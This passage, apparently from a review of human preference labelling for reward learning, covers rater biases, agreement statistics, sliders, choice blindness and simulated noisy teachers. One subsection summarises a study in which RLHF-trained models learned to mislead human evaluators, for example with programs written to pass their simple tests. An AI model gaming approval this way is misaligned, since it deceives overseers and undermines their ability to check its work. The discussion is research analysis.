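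Part of that correlation arises because the first five items are also among the 30. If every placement were independent, this overlap alone would give a correlation of √(5/30), or 0.41. The correlations for numbers are not much higher than that. Those for arcs are clearly higher, but some sets contained mostly long arcs and others mostly short ones, which would also make early and late counts agree. The experiments are better evidence that people quickly settle on a rough scale than that they keep using a bad one.

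Zhang and colleagues also suspect carry-over from one set to the next, although they told people that each new set would differ. People put too many numbers from a 0–40 set into the upper bins, and too few from a 0–1,000 set. This direction is puzzling, because someone who has just seen numbers in the hundreds should find 40 small and use the lower bins. Each person saw the sets in a different random order, so it is hard to explain the pattern from this experiment.

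The safest remedy is to choose the anchor deliberately. Before scoring begins, raters can watch a very poor clip, an average one and a very good one, each shown with its score. Otherwise the first clips they see will become the anchor.

### Left and right

People comparing clips side by side don't need a private rating scale, but they may favour one side. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts compare pairs of Chinese paintings labelled A and B, with ties allowed. Individual experts chose A in between 52.8% and 70.0% of their comparisons.

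If paintings had been assigned to A at random, an unbiased expert should have chosen A no more than about half the time. But we can't tell from these figures whether experts had a habit of picking A or A was more often the better painting. Experts who worked on the same category of painting saw the same pairs, so any such imbalance in the pairs would have affected all of them.

Even a modest preference for one side would matter for close pairs. If a viewer picks the left clip 60% of the time when two clips are equally good, this bias adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the left clip's log-odds in the Bradley–Terry formula, as much as a return gap of 0.37 JNDs. For the walking robot, whose JND is 3 points, appearing on the left would be worth about 1.1 points. Showing each pair in both left-right orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the bias if it stays constant. If that takes too long, randomising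 the sides stops the bias from favouring one agent, though it still makes some individual answers wrong.

### The rater's state

Raters' preferences can also change as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour such replies.

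Collecting more answers would not help. If strained annotators give a fifth of the answers, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, that reply's share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, however many people answer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a reward difference of only 0.12, about a tenth of a JND.

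Training can magnify the effect of a reward shift. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For an ideally trained model with penalty strength λ, a reward shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them when λ = 0.1.

Annotators who share working conditions can also drift together, which makes their answers less independent. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent people.

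Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these rates to illustrate the mechanism. They offer a hypothesis and an audit method, but did not measure any preference annotators. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which are different jobs. The most direct of their five predictions is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. Most of the others concern the replies of finished models. Even if those predictions came true, they would be weak evidence about the annotators, because a company might have made its model warm on purpose.

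The idea is still easy to test in a new audit. Auditors can show the same pairs early and late in a session and record when each person answered and what they had recently seen. Reusing identical pairs matters because an agent that improves during training produces different clips later, which would shift people's answers even if their standards stayed the same. A single changed answer is weak evidence, since Zhao and colleagues' experts gave the same answer to a repeated pair 78 to 93% of the time. Many changes in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

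### Scores against comparisons

Zhao and colleagues had three panels of five experts each score 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brushwork. After a two-day rest, the same experts compared 612 pairs of those paintings.

The experts used the scale very differently. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may reflect the paintings, since each panel saw different ones. But all the experts had studied example paintings for every score level and could look at them again while scoring, which should have reduced the differences.

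A difference in average scores can mislead an audit if different raters score agents A and B. If the strictest expert had scored A and the most generous had scored B, B would have gained 1.35 points on a five-point scale from the difference between raters alone. Raters who often use extreme scores cause a different problem, because they have more influence on how agents rank by simple average. The scores of someone who alternates between 1 and 5 are about 2.4 times as spread out as those of someone who uses 2, 3 and 4 equally.

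Some raters give higher scores than others, and some use more of the scale. Analysts often correct for both by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This works well when everyone has scored the same clips. If one rater got better clips, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

The experts agreed more when making comparisons, but this doesn't show that their judgements were more accurate, because nobody knows the true quality of a painting. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the quality differences themselves by instructing a language model to write legal documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". For each of 30 tasks, practising lawyers either compared documents in pairs or scored them one at a time with a rubric, a checklist that awards and deducts points. The 51 lawyers gave 1,530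 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

| Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings: similarity of the experts' rankings (Kendall's W, from 0 to 1) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Paintings: pairs on which all five experts agree | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Paintings: total expert time | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |
| Legal documents: pairs in which the document built to be better wins | 54.2% | 66.9% |
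| Legal documents: median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For the second row, Zhao and colleagues turned the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, so the higher agreement doesn't come only from the larger number of comparisons. Familiarity with the paintings may have raised agreement, because the experts always scored them before comparing them.

The *JudgmentBench* results of 54.2% for rubric scoring and 66.9% for comparison can be read roughly as accuracy on a psychometric function, with equal rubric scores counted as half right. On Thurstone's assumptions, they correspond to sensitivities of about 0.15 and 0.62. Both are below the 0.95 needed for 75% correct, so the lawyers found these differences hard to judge with either method.

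Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from length. Better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after rewriting the weaker document to reverse which was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing, assuming that it helps when the better document is longer as much as it hurts when it is shorter. Removing that part would lower the comparisons' accuracy from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. This may be too harsh, because a thorough legal document often has to be long, and the rubric scores have no matching correction. Still, the result shows that people comparing two items can favour whatever is easiest to see, which in robot clips might be speed.

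A rubric is also different from a score out of ten. Yang and colleagues found that documents from different quality levels got the same points on individual checklist items about three quarters of the time. The rubrics probably failed partly because their items covered the wrong things. A rubric that more closely matched the differences built into the documents might do much better.

The two studies seem to disagree about time because they collected different numbers of answers. The art experts took about seven seconds to score a painting on one quality and eight or nine to compare a pair on it, but 50 paintings needed 612 comparisons. Comparisons save time when each score requires a long checklist, but they can take far longer than scoring when there are many items and each score is quick.

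Comparisons also don't remove every difference between raters. The art experts' use of "tie" ranged from 0% to 25.7% of answers. An audit based only on comparisons can't show whether the winning clip is acceptable, since a robot that falls once may beat one that falls twice.

Zhao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They used comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale with a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two ways of doing the calculation gave almost identical results, which shows that the result is stable but not that it is correct. In a robot audit, clips that everyone calls unacceptable, adequate or excellent could set the scale.

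### Sliders

A slider keeps the comparison but also lets people report how strongly they prefer one clip. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, use a bar that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, through 0 to +1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, a person who makes no errors sets it at

return gap / (α × largest possible gap),

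and leaves it at the end of the bar when the result would go beyond ±1. The number α describes how readily the person uses the ends. If the largest possible gap is 20 points, a person with α = 1 answers a 5-point gap with 0.25. A person with α = 0.25 moves the slider all the way to the end, and does the same for a 15-point gap. The two people may see and value the clips identically.

Wilde and colleagues tested sliders online, using a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) that served drinks. People answered ten questions with the slider and ten by choosing one trajectory or "about equal". Eighteen people took part in one study and 14 in another. In both, reward functions learned from slider answers predicted people's later answers better than those learned from choices (p < .001).

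Those later answers also came from the slider, which may have favoured the method trained on slider answers. When people saw the trajectory that scored highest under each learned reward function, they did not rate the one from the slider method significantly higher. They also found the slider somewhat harder to use and not significantly more expressive.

The noise in people's settings explains part of this. Wilde and colleagues estimated from pilot trials that the settings had a standard deviation of 0.35 on the bar. With that much noise, two settings have to be about 0.33 apart for the answers to be in the right order 75% of the time, so the bar's 21 positions contain only about six reliable steps. In their main simulations, where sliders clearly helped, they had assumed a standard deviation of 0.1.

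Under the same model, if α and the noise are known and the ends of the bar are ignored, one slider answer about two nearly equal clips gives as much information about the gap between them as 1.6 plain choices between the clips. For a gap that should be marked halfway along one side of the bar, it gives as much as 3.4 plain choices. A slider is therefore most useful for measuring differences that people already see clearly, and it does little to reveal differences near the threshold.

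The gain also depends on knowing α. If an analyst assumes α = 1 for someone whose real value is 0.5, every gap rated below the end of the bar comes out twice as large as it should. Doubling all rewards preserves their order, so the error doesn't change the best trajectory for a reward learned from this person alone. But when the analyst pools several people, those who move the slider furthest count most. Wilde and colleagues avoid this by estimating α for each person along with the reward. An auditor can make the estimate more reliable by including a few pairs that differ by known amounts in one obvious feature and asking everyone to judge the size of those differences.

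## Records and tests of human labels on text and agent transcripts

Eyesight matters little when people compare two texts, because they can read both as often as they like. They can still miss a false claim, lose track of a long report or care about different qualities. Text also has no known return like the robot's, so researchers often can't say which answer was right and instead report how often people agree. If small differences are as hard to judge in text as in robot clips, people should agree less when the compared systems are closer in quality.

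### Close systems and distant systems

For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired experts to rank long reports written by six AI systems that search scientific papers. The experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts ranked each set, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two judgements each.

The experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs when the reports came from the two best systems, and on 73.1% when they came from the best and the worst. The difference is in the expected direction, but the six systems make 15 pairings with only about 40 comparisons each on average, and chance would produce a difference this large roughly one time in ten. Agreement across all six systems was only 55.0%, even though many of those pairs were less evenly matched than the top two.

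Much of the disagreement was about ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other picked a report. A more lenient count raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. They describe this as half credit, but half credit on the 45% of pairs where the experts disagreed could add at most 22.5 points. If the lenient count gave full credit, one expert called a tie and the other picked a report in 28% of pairs, and the two picked opposite reports in only 17%. The experts would then have differed more in when they called a tie than in which report they thought better.

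Agreement was lower still for fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by advanced language models. For each pair, they had to choose one story on each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then one overall, with no option to call a tie. On average, any two readers agreed 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest on empathy, at 59.2%.

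An earlier study scored stories on the same five qualities but included human writers and much weaker models. Its averages over five readers had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.27 for the newer stories. This fits the idea that readers agree less when stories are closer in quality, although the readers and the answer format also differed between the studies.

The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that they could recognise a clear difference. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would produce about one unanimous pair in 60 on any single question, and three or more about 7% of the time. Nobody had separately measured the quality difference in those pairs.

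### What an α of 0.070 means

The fiction readers' agreement corresponds to a Krippendorff's α of 0.070. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The readers disagreed 46.1% of the time, and would have disagreed about 49.6% of the time by chance, so α = 1 − 0.461/0.496 = 0.070. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance predicts. Cohen's κ, which is common in studies with two raters, makes a similar correction for chance.

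An α near zero does not have to mean that people are guessing. Suppose every pair has a better story, equally often on the left and the right, and each reader finds it with probability a. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and

α = (2a − 1)².

At the JND, where a is 75%, α is 0.25. An α of 0.070 corresponds to 63% accuracy, and a majority vote of seven readers with that accuracy would be right 77% of the time. But the same α could come from readers who notice everything in both stories and have different tastes, in which case there may be no right answer.

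### Noise, taste and shifting standards

A vote can split because readers' impressions are noisy, because their tastes consistently differ, or because one reader's standard shifts with the wording of the question, the order of the texts or whatever comes to mind. Researchers can separate these causes by asking some questions more than once.

| What the researcher compares | What lowers agreement |
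|---|---|
| One person's two answers to the same question | Random error |
| One person's answers to two wordings of the question | Random error and shifting standards |
| Two people's answers to the same question | Random error and settled differences between people |

If each reader has a fixed probability of picking text A, the rate at which readers agree with themselves minus the rate at which they agree with each other equals twice the variance of that probability across readers. For example, if half the readers always pick A and half always pick B, the variance is 0.25. Readers then agree with themselves 100% of the time and with a randomly chosen other reader 50% of the time. If every reader picks A at random half the time, both rates are 50%.

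A person with no opinion changes answers in much the same way as a person with a noisy impression. Pairs with a large, known difference can help tell them apart, because answers based on noisy impressions become accurate on those pairs and guesses do not. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while others read it as "comforting", will look like someone with a different taste, so researchers have to ask people what they understood by the question.

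The fiction readers never judged the same pair twice, so we can't calculate how much of their disagreement came from taste. There is some evidence that taste mattered. One reader preferred the models trained to reason at length in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%, while choosing at random would rarely produce a figure above 63%. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice also closely matched the choice on at least one quality, which the paper takes as a sign of coherent judgement. But a reader who picked an overall favourite at random and then also picked it for empathy would produce the same match.

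### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for changes in individuals' ratings in two existing datasets, both with scales up to 100. In one, where people rated chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers took 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. These shares don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on content, so a changed score for a greeting would almost certainly count as "no opinion".

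In the other set, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so these differences could come from the wording or from ordinary noise. If these ratings were as noisy as the slider settings in Wilde and colleagues' pilot trials, 23% of repeated ratings would differ by more than 30 points even with identical wording.

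Inconsistency may also bias results. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This link may partly be an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Discarding inconsistent annotators would be risky without checking whether the others are more accurate.

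Companies that buy labels have a related problem, because they need to know whether an annotator is trying. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two checks, one against an expert's answers and one against the annotator's own earlier answers. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The expected agreement rates are

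with the expert: (1 + cη)/2,

with oneself: (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2.

Here c measures how strongly annotators and experts lean the same way. For a single pair, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers text A and q is the probability that an expert does. The chance that a careful person changes their answer is δ/2.

Suppose both probabilities are 60% on every pair, so c is 0.04. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who guesses on half the pairs agrees 51% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 27,000 pairs. If δ is 0.2, the careful annotator repeats an answer 90% of the time and the one who guesses on half the pairs does so 70% of the time, so about 39 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart.

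That advantage depends on the reason for the 60–40 split. In the model, the split comes from settled differences between people, so each careful person gives mostly the same answer twice. If everyone instead had a noisy impression and picked A with probability 0.6 each time, a careful annotator would repeat an answer only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Repeating questions would then be no better than asking an expert. Zhao and colleagues' art experts repeated most of their answers, which fits the model's assumption better, but this may not hold for close pairs in other tasks.

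Repetition also can't show that an annotator is right. Someone who always picks the longer text will be perfectly consistent with very little effort.

### Choices that people did not make

People may also fail to notice when someone changes their recorded answer. In the original "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly swapped the photograph of the face a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) tried the same with chatbot replies in *Aligning to Illusions*.

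Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short replies side by side. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, each person saw the reply they had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other reply.

People reported 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or did not mention the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 people, 39 reported none of their four swaps. A swap counted as reported only if the person explicitly stated that the reply was not the one they had chosen. Language models sorted the written reasons, and Wu describes a manual check of the sorting by content.

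| What people wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They said it was the wrong reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| They described the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| They described the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| They gave a vague reason that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% covers different kinds of behaviour. In about a fifth of the swaps, people defended a text they had rejected. In a third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Forty percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who had reported none during the task.

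A low reporting rate could also reflect a strict criterion, since paid workers may hesitate to tell an employer that its website is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that people had reported a swap on 1% of the unaltered pages. The 9% rate on the swapped pages would then give a sensitivity of about 1.0, slightly more than people need to get 75% of two-way comparisons right. The criterion would be 1.8, which is extremely cautious.

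Comparing two texts requires people to tell two visible replies apart, whereas noticing a swap requires them to reread a single reply, remember the earlier one and doubt what they read on the page. Wu's participants matched the dataset's existing preference labels on 56.1% of pairs, which is low but clearly above chance for 1,000 choices. A direct test would be to show people some pairs again, side by side, and check whether they repeat their choices. If they repeat them reliably but miss swaps of the same pairs, the cause is memory or trust.

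The swaps also came after people had chosen, so they did not make the original choices wrong. Wu treats unreported swaps as a sign of unstable labels and separately tests how corrupted labels affect reward models. The human experiment can't establish how many ordinary labels are wrong, but it does show that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the annotator made. If an auditor's software mixes up A and B, annotators who review their answers may not notice. Showing both texts on the review page would be a better safeguard.

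### When training makes mistakes harder to see

The studies above used fixed texts, but a model trained on people's approval can change its texts in ways that make mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

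The researchers trained the models with rewards that imitated human approval. For the passages, the reward came from a model fitted to people's evaluations of answers or, in another version, to votes between chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written simple tests. The models barely improved at either task, but people approved wrong outputs much more often. This false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for passages with the first reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

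The higher false positive rate could reflect a more generous criterion or lower sensitivity. A more generous criterion alone would also have raised the approval rate for correct outputs. Wen and colleagues do not state that rate in the text, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If q is the share of correct outputs, H the share of correct outputs approved and F the false positive rate, then

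approval rate = qH + (1 − q)F,

error rate = q(1 − H) + (1 − q)F.

If training leaves q unchanged, the changes in the approval and error rates add up to 2(1 − q) times the change in F. For passages with the first reward model, the approval rate rose by 6.0 points, the error rate by 15.6 and F by 24.1, so q is about 0.55. Putting this value into the error formula gives H before and after training.

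| Task | Correct outputs approved (estimate) | Wrong outputs approved | Sensitivity, d′ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of answers | 56% → 47% | 41% → 65% | 0.4 → −0.5 |
| Passages, votes between chatbots | 62% → 64% | 47% → 70% | 0.4 → −0.2 |
| Programs | 63% → 62% | 30% → 48% | 0.9 → 0.4 |

The estimates suggest that sensitivity fell. If only the criterion had moved for programs, people would have approved about 79% of the correct ones after training. For passages, sensitivity became negative, meaning people approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. The figures are approximate because the false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The estimate for correct programs is especially uncertain because only about a fifth of the programs were correct.

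Sensitivity depends on the texts as well as the evaluator, and training had changed the texts. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. False positives rose much less when the researchers trained on true correctness instead.

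The passage result may not apply widely. The listed training inputs include the question and the possible answers, but not the passage. If the model couldn't consult the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and training would mainly have rewarded it for being more persuasive. The program task doesn't have this problem, though its reward was much cruder than a real evaluator's judgement. Later studies of agent transcripts, such as those below, mostly measure whether people agree, so they don't test the finding.

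### High agreement on agent transcripts

People can agree very well about text when they have a precise question and the whole record. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 216 complete runs by AI agents that used software tools. Each run had its own safety criteria. For example, when a user asked an agent to book theatre tickets without naming the group or the account, the agent had to notice the missing details before booking. The annotators labelled each run safe, unsafe or failed, and agreed on 210 of 216.

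The agents' published safety rates imply that about a third of the runs were safe, so the annotators did not agree merely because nearly all the runs deserved the same label. Two people who assigned labels at those rates without reading the runs would agree about 56% of the time. Correcting for that gives a κ of roughly 0.94. *Hippo* (2026) reports a similar κ of 0.95 for two annotators who agreed on 195 of 200 records of web agents.

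High agreement is consistent with the results for close pairs, because Chen and colleagues' annotators checked whether a stated kind of mistake had occurred. That is more like asking whether a robot touched the table than which of two good walks is better. Agreement falls when the question leaves more to judgement. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), annotators decided whether an agent had respected safety boundaries throughout a conversation, and pairs of them agreed on 128 of 160 complete runs. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts agreed on 85% of 40 borderline cases from phone-operating agents. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. Each matched the benchmark's label for the type of harm in 80 to 88% of runs, but two of them matched the label for how the agent had failed in only 70% and 60%.

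Agreement can depend on what annotators are asked, even when they read the same runs. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators scored the risk of an agent's actions and its helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 91.5% of the time for risk but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. The high agreement on risk may partly reflect how rare risky actions were. If 95% of the runs deserved a 0 for risk, two people who gave zeros at that rate without reading would agree more than 90% of the time. A raw agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used.

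Annotators can agree far more often than chance and still be wrong. The two annotators in *LPS-BENCH* read the same records and applied the same criteria, so they could easily make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, 97% agreement would imply that each was right about 98.6% of the time. But if 20 of the runs contained a harmful step that the record left out, both annotators would call those runs safe and their agreement would stay just as high. Likewise, two evaluators who test a faulty program with the same simple inputs will both approve it. To measure accuracy, researchers need runs with faults that they planted themselves or confirmed by some means other than the annotators' reading.

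Agreement between people and an automatic judge has the same weakness, and it can look higher when researchers leave out disputed cases. In Chen and colleagues' study, a language model matched the human label on 202 of the 210 runs on which the annotators agreed, or 96.2%. This figure excludes the six runs on which they disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. Counting those six as mismatches would lower it to 93.5%.

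## Simulations of what comparison errors do to a learned reward

Researchers simulate annotators to measure how much comparison errors harm a reward model. They need to know which answers are wrong, which is rarely possible with human labels, and agreement between annotators is not enough to measure the harm. In a simulation, they start from a task with a known reward, have a program compare the clips, and add errors of their choosing.

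### Simulated teachers

Simulation also takes much less human time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used up to 80,000 answers per run to teach a simulated robot arm to hammer a nail, and ran each experiment ten times. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 89 hours to give 80,000 answers.

Most of this work uses the simulated teachers that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) published in *B-Pref*. These programs all have access to the true return of every clip.

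| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the next one |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips have low returns |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are nearly the same |

The mistake teacher is the least like a person with limited eyesight. Its psychometric function is flat, with 90% accuracy whether the gap is small or large. The myopic teacher is more plausible but quite extreme, since the last ten steps of a 50-step clip get 65% of the weight and the first ten get 1%.

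The stochastic teacher makes more mistakes on closer pairs. With β = 1, its JND is 1.10 reward units. That is about 2% of the maximum reward for a 50-step clip of the simulated walker (50 points), but only 0.4% of the maximum for a 25-step clip of a robot arm (250 points). The same β therefore simulates a much more discerning viewer on the arm tasks.

Lee and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic ones. On a four-legged robot, ties and skips gave better results than perfect answers. Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed also helped there, although it produced more ties. This benefit may not carry over to people, who make many of their mistakes on those pairs instead of reporting a tie.

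These teachers are still in use. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five kinds of error at once to every question. The main experiments in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) use a scripted teacher that compares true rewards.

### How small a gap the "equal" teacher can see

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, describe the equal teacher as calling a tie when two returns differ by less than 0.5% of the average return. That sounds superhuman, but the average is for a whole episode, while the teacher compares short clips. The rule in *B-Pref* is

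threshold = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × average episode return.

With 50-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, this is 0.5% of an episode's return, or 10% of an average clip's.

When a walker averages 800 points per episode, the simulated teacher calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than 4 points, where a clip can earn at most 50. Early in training, when the walker averages 100, the teacher calls them equal only if they differ by less than half a point. Human thresholds are probably larger. In the CLARIFY tests, people who knew the walker well had more trouble comparing clips 10 points or 1 point apart than clips 30 points apart. The five people who compared four-legged gaits kept answering "can't decide" until the distance between gaits reached somewhere between half and three quarters of the largest in their test. These figures come from different tasks and rewards,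 so the comparison is rough.

The threshold is more realistic than the teacher's behaviour just above it. The teacher calls a tie at a gap of 3.9 points but is always right at 4.1. This is Luce's semiorder without random error, and the teacher never guesses below the threshold.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted errors that fall on the pairs people find hard. They define N as the chance that a teacher reverses the correct answer for a given pair. For errors based on similarity,

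N = min(1, 1/d²),

where d is the distance between the two clips' lists of states and actions. In another version, a neural network first compresses each clip, and d is the distance between the compressed versions. For errors based on margin,

N = 1 if |predicted return gap| < t, and N = 0 otherwise.

The predicted gap comes from the reward model being trained, and the researchers set t so that the chosen share of answers is wrong.

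Both formulas produce more errors on close pairs than an inability to see differences could cause, since a viewer who sees no difference still guesses right half the time. The margin rule mislabels every close pair, and the similarity rule does the same whenever d is 1 or less. If errors came only from guessing on indistinguishable pairs, 80% of pairs would have to be indistinguishable for 40% of the answers to be wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a more natural rule in its proofs, a logistic curve on which the chance of error is 50% at the boundary between good and bad examples and falls with distance from it.

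The next table compares these teachers with the five people who judged gaits for Kadokawa and colleagues, assuming that 80% of their choices on the closest pairs were right.

| Who answers | Very close pair | Very clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake teacher | 90% right, 10% wrong | 90% right, 10% wrong |
| Equal teacher | Tie | Right |
| Stochastic teacher | About half right | Almost always right |
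| Margin errors | Always wrong | Right |
| Five people | About 60% "can't decide", 32% right, 8% wrong | Right |

### A correction that can backfire

Li and colleagues tested these errors on six simulated tasks: a walker, a running cheetah, a four-legged robot, and a robot arm that hammers a nail, presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. They made 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the answers wrong and trained mainly with RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues for handling wrong labels.

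RIME relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. An answer that is very unlikely under the current reward model is therefore probably a mistake. RIME ignores answers whose probability under the model is too low, and reverses those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. This works well against random mistakes. With 30% of answers reversed at random, the arm trained by Cheng and colleagues pressed the button in 80% of attempts, compared with 22% for PEBBLE, the uncorrected method on which RIME builds.

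Errors on close pairs are harder to catch this way. When the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a wrong answer is as probable as a right one, so RIME has no basis for flagging it. The table shows the cheetah's average final return in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Wrong answers | Random errors, RIME | Random errors, PEBBLE | Margin errors, RIME | Margin errors, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
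| 10% | 652 | 635 | 550 | 672 |
| 20% | 555 | 584 | 455 | 488 |
| 30% | 473 | 466 | 182 | 322 |
| 40% | 309 | 234 | 2 | 188 |

Each figure averages only five runs, which varied a lot, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The two methods were also trained on different wrong answers, because the margin rule depends on each method's own reward model. Still, at a 40% rate of margin errors, RIME learned almost nothing, while PEBBLE learned something.

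How often the correction lowered returns depended on the task. Across eight kinds of error at four rates each, RIME's average return was below PEBBLE's in 19 of 32 cases for the cheetah, 11 for the walker and 4 for the four-legged robot. On the arm tasks RIME's return was usually higher, except in hammering, where it was lower in 7 of the 12 cases with similarity errors, margin errors or a mixture of the two. Li and colleagues summarise the results less favourably, saying that RIME fails to come first in most cases on the three walking and running tasks. But they compare it with three uncorrected methods at once, one of which will sometimes score highest by chance.

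Some errors on close pairs are less harmful. With 40% of answers wrong, RIME's walker reached a return of 360 under errors based on raw distance, but only 120 under random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them does little damage.

They found the same when the teacher was a vision-language model, an AI system that reads images. When it judged how well a cart balanced a pole, 46% of its answers were wrong, mostly on pairs where the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. In a harder task, where an arm pushed a football into a goal, the model was wrong equally often, and the agent failed with either kind of error.

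*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, which also puts most errors on close pairs. This changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet learning followed the same trend as without errors, although the paper suggests that the trend may take more comparisons to appear clearly. Under this formula the better option is always more likely to win, so extra answers gradually outweigh the mistakes, whereas under the margin rule extra answers only repeat the same mistakes.

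A perceptual limit normally produces errors of the first kind. The exception is a viewer who ignores a feature altogether, like the one who only counted jolts. Margin errors model that viewer better than they model someone who can't quite see which robot is faster.

### Wu's corrupted labels

Wu, whose annotators mostly failed to report swapped choices, also tested how swapped labels affect a reward model. Using 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot replies, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the pairs and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

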